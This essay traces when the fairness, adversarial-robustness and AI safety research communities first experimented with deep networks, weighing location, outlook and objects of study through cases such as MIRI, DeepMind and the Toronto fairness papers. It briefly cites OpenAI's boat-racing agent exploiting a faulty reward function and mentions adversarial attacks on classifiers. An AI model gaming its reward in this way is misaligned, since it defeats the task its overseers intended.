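If we date each community by its first experiment on a deep network, the order matches the common account, but the gaps between the dates don't fit it. The two communities inside machine learning are 23 months apart, while fairness and AI safety are only 13 months apart. A theory about insiders and outsiders does not explain the larger gap.

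The fairness methods of November 2015 were attempts to solve a problem, whereas OpenAI's boat experiment only demonstrated one. Counting only attempted solutions, AI safety is 19 months behind fairness. Szegedy and colleagues had already tried a solution in their first paper, mixing a changing pool of adversarial examples into the training data of a small network. The gain was in accuracy on ordinary digits, not in resistance to attack. The network's error fell below 1.2%, compared with about 1.6% for a network of that size with a standard form of training.

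An earlier experiment, from month 48, may count as AI safety research. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, tested whether a network's confidence could be used to detect its mistakes and unfamiliar inputs. They cited *Concrete Problems*, which includes unfamiliar inputs among its five problems, but the citation doesn't establish that AI safety motivated the experiment.

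Motives are hard to infer from machine-learning papers. Hendrycks later said that he and his co-authors wrote their 2021 agenda for academics, many of whom would not have welcomed a full discussion of existential risk (the risk of human extinction or something comparably bad). If researchers were already playing down such worries in 2016, some early safety papers now look like ordinary machine-learning papers, and the delay was shorter than 50 months.

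The order changes if other markers are used to date when each field took up deep learning. Fairness came first if its prototypes of June 2013 count as a small neural network. If the marker is when neural networks became common practice, AI safety comes before fairness, because most of the few safety experiments in 2017 used them and most fairness papers on tabular data did not. Only AI safety has a clear date for an agenda.

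The definition of AI safety matters even more. *What Is AI Safety?* (2025) discusses a simple definition that covers any research aimed at preventing or reducing harm from AI systems. Under that definition, the Cagliari group's work on malware detectors would count as AI safety research, and AI safety's delay would fall to 11 months.

Measuring from when each community organised shortens the gap between fairness and safety research by only one month, from 13 months to 12. *Activism by the AI Community* (2020) dates the first FAT/ML workshop to December 2014 and a landmark conference on safe and beneficial AI, held in Puerto Rico, to January 2015. Fairness researchers took up deep networks 11 months after the workshop, and safety researchers did so 23 months after the conference.

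### Why three communities are not enough

The philosopher John Stuart Mill's method of difference is a way to identify a cause by comparing two cases that are alike in every respect but one. If the outcomes differ, that respect must be at least part of the cause.

Comparing the three communities does not separate the effect of location from that of outlook, because typical insiders ran experiments and typical outsiders preferred theory. The communities also differed in funding, in the computing costs of their experiments and in their members' doctoral training.

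Smaller groups offer more variety. This table sorts some of them by location and by whether they put theory or experiments first, with the month of the first relevant experiment where there was one:

| | Theory first | Experiments first |
|---|---|---|
| Inside machine learning | Dwork and colleagues on fairness (2011): no trained model. Berkeley's game between a person and a robot (2016): still no deep networks in 2018. Orseau and Armstrong on interruption (2016): proofs only | Szegedy and colleagues: month 14. Edwards and Storkey: month 37. Clark and Amodei's boat: month 50 |
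| Outside machine learning | MIRI: an agenda in month 45, no experiments | Saunders and colleagues (2017): a partial case, since most of them were at Oxford, which had machine-learning researchers of its own |

None of the theory-first work used deep networks, wherever it was done. This seems to favour outlook as the explanation, though much of the pattern is true by definition, because people who put experiments first run experiments. A fair test needs evidence of researchers' outlook from before they ran their experiments. Soares's 2015 essay provides this for MIRI, but few others explained their outlook in advance.

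Preferring theory is also different from believing that advanced AI will be a utility maximiser. Amodei and colleagues noted that MIRI had studied some of the same problems they had, "albeit at a more philosophical level". People can share a worry, and even expect the same future, but disagree about whether to start by writing proofs or programs.

The most useful cases would be outsiders who put experiments first, but there are hardly any. The Cagliari group comes close if "outside" means outside deep learning. Biggio and colleagues worked in engineering and computer science departments at three universities. Their attack works on any classifier whose score has a gradient, so a small neural network was one more target.

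### The case for location

Hendrycks and Thomas Woodside make the best general argument for location in a 2022 series of essays on AI safety. They argue that a field with problems to solve cannot choose its paradigm, meaning its shared methods and assumptions. They give the example of computer vision, which many researchers in the 1980s treated as applied mathematics, partly because mathematical solutions have attractive properties. But this kind of mathematics did not solve image recognition, so the researchers had to change their methods.

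Machine-learning researchers are under pressure to change methods because they compete on shared tests such as ImageNet, where anyone who ignores the winning method falls visibly behind. MIRI's researchers worked on proofs about trustworthy successors, which had no score for a neural network to beat, so better networks gave them no reason to stop. Hendrycks and Woodside wanted to advise safety researchers, not explain dates, but their argument implies that people outside machine learning would switch last.

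The events of 2016 fit this prediction, since an experiment came soon after the insiders' agenda but none came soon after MIRI's. The insiders also had better equipment. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), which describes the boat, says the company had recently begun running experiments with Universe, its own software for training and measuring agents. A theorist at MIRI who wanted to try something similar would first have had to find or build such software.

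Fairness research is harder to fit into this argument. Researchers feel pressure from the tests in their own subject, which may differ from the tests their colleagues use. *Learning Fair Representations* (Zemel, Wu and colleagues, June 2013) compared its prototypes with versions of naive Bayes and logistic regression. Four of the five researchers worked in the same University of Toronto department where Hinton and two students had built AlexNet the year before, but they did not use a deep network.

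Two of them, Zemel and Swersky, used deep networks 29 months later in *The Variational Fair Autoencoder* (Louizos, Swersky and colleagues, 2015). The paper returned to the same problem with the same three datasets (German Credit, Adult and the records of 147,473 patients), divided into training and test sets in the same way. This is the closest the record comes to Mill's method, because the problem, the data, the university and two of the researchers stayed the same.

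The available tools had changed between the 2013 and 2015 papers. Welling, an author of the 2015 paper, co-invented the variational autoencoder after the 2013 paper came out. Neither a new employer nor a new belief about future AI seems to explain the delay.

A defender of location could reply that researchers hear about new tools from their colleagues. Edwards and Storkey, who had no co-author from Toronto or Amsterdam, took their main idea from recent machine-learning work on adapting a model to new kinds of data and built their networks with free software. People inside the field could evidently pick up a new technique quickly once it suited their problem. On this version of the argument, location explains how fast researchers can adopt neural networks once their problem gives them a reason to.

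### The case for outlook

MIRI is the best evidence that outlook explains the order. Its pessimism about making neural networks safe can explain why it was looking for an alternative to gradient descent in 2018. Lack of access cannot be the reason, because by 2017 MIRI had funding and knew people at Google Brain.

*Another argument against utility-centric alignment paradigms*, a version of the essay on Bostrom's software engineers discussed earlier, suggests that early writers could hardly picture general intelligence as anything but a utility maximiser because they had no working alternative.

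Researchers at Anthropic found a mechanism in small language models called an induction head, which looks for an earlier occurrence of the current string of text and predicts that it will continue the same way. If "Ada Lovelace" has already appeared in a text, the model can use this to complete the name the next time it reaches "Ada". Induction heads work very differently from AIXI, which searches through possible worlds and actions for the highest expected value. The essay's author accepts that larger models might still contain such a search, but thinks that if AI safety research were starting today, people would consider utility maximisers much less likely than they did twenty years earlier.

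The same habits of thought existed inside universities. Andrus, Dean and colleagues, several of them from Berkeley, wrote in *AI Development for the Public Interest* (2021) that AI safety research worked at the most general level and treated machine learning as a mere tool. They noted that its formal work often relied on ideas from economics, such as perfectly rational agents.

However, the dates do not fit this explanation very well. Both 2016 agendas came out two years before GPT, so safety researchers could turn to machine learning without a new picture of general intelligence. Taylor and her colleagues at MIRI changed their minds about what mattered but still ran no experiments.

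Thinking in terms of maximisers is also compatible with studying neural networks. Burden and colleagues note that reinforcement-learning agents typically learn to maximise expected reward. Somebody who feared maximisers could therefore treat a game-playing network as a small maximiser, and OpenAI's boat-racing agent behaved roughly as that person would expect. A belief in maximisers may have had more influence on which networks safety researchers studied than on whether they studied networks at all.

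### People choose where they work

The effects of location and outlook are hard to separate because people choose employers partly by outlook. In a hypothetical group of 100 researchers who worry about advanced AI, 50 prefer experiments and 50 prefer theory. If 40 of the experimenters and 10 of the theorists join machine-learning laboratories, and everyone does the kind of work they already preferred, 80% of the researchers in the laboratories will run experiments, compared with 20% elsewhere. Location will appear to make a difference of 60 percentage points, even though it has no effect.

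The company people keep can also influence their outlook. In the essay on utility maximisers, the writer admits to having maintained a high estimate of the danger from AI partly to avoid embarrassment and partly for fear of losing status among people who shared that estimate, though this is only one person's account.

Researchers who had published no deep-learning work before they moved are more informative. Leike and Orseau were both theorists when they joined DeepMind, and by November 2017 both had co-written a DeepMind paper that tested deep-learning agents in small simulated worlds. Their earlier papers gave no sign of this change, which is some evidence that the laboratory influenced them, though either man may have decided to change his methods before he applied.

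Selection affects the date for adversarial examples most. Szegedy and colleagues already worked on deep networks, so their main subject was bound to be a deep network. Month 14 is when deep-learning researchers published a weakness in their own models, so it does not measure how long an existing community took to adopt a new kind of model.

The security researchers who had attacked classifiers since 2004 are a fairer comparison with MIRI, because they too had a research subject before 2012. But their experiment in month 11 used a network with one hidden layer, so it does not show how quickly they took up deep learning. The common account's clearest example of early uptake is therefore a group that did not have to take up deep learning.

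### What each community was worried about

What researchers studied may matter more than their location or outlook. Credit scores, spam filters and image classifiers already existed, so fairness and robustness researchers could test them. AI safety researchers worried about highly capable agents that nobody had built. If so, researchers take up neural networks when the systems they worry about, or convincing stand-ins for them, are neural networks.

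Several histories fit this account. Silva and Oduro describe AI ethics as growing out of studies of deployed systems in face analysis, health care and search. Andrus and colleagues say fairness researchers focused on individual models and imperfect datasets, while safety researchers focused on long-term outcomes. *Studying People to Study AI* links the formal organisation of both fields to the spread of AI in practice. Burden and colleagues say deep learning showed what advanced AI could look like and so encouraged safety researchers to run experiments.

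What each field studied could also explain why fairness research took up deep learning 23 months after adversarial-robustness research did, a gap that location and outlook cannot explain. Deep networks took over image recognition almost at once, but lenders and courts still relied largely on simpler models.

The starting point for AI safety may need to change too, because a game-playing agent pursues a goal, unlike an image classifier. In December 2013, DeepMind released its first deep network that learned to play Atari games. The boat experiment came 36 months later, close to the 37 months that fairness researchers took after ImageNet. The close match is partly luck, since counting to the human-preference experiments instead gives 42 months. Even so, the later starting point removes most of AI safety's extra delay.

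Location also fails to explain one case in fairness research. Researchers used deep networks on tables of personal data in 2015, more than two years before *Gender Shades* tested systems that analyse faces. If location explained the order, the work on faces would have come first, because deep networks were standard for recognising faces well before they were common in lending. The 2015 researchers were trying out a promising new method, which the companies that made decisions about people had not forced them to use.

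Having real machines to study does not by itself lead researchers to neural networks if they already have methods they trust. Andrus and colleagues also examined research on robots and other automated systems that work with people. These machines existed, but much of the research drew on control theory, the mathematics of keeping systems such as aircraft stable, and on a culture of safety guarantees from aerospace.

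In AI safety, the object of study is also hard to separate from the researcher's outlook. A lender's scoring system is the same object of study whatever a fairness researcher believes about the future. But whether an Atari-playing network was a useful stand-in for a dangerous agent depended on what a safety researcher expected dangerous agents to be like. Someone who expected them to be large neural networks could have begun experiments in December 2013, while someone who expected a different kind of system had nothing to test.
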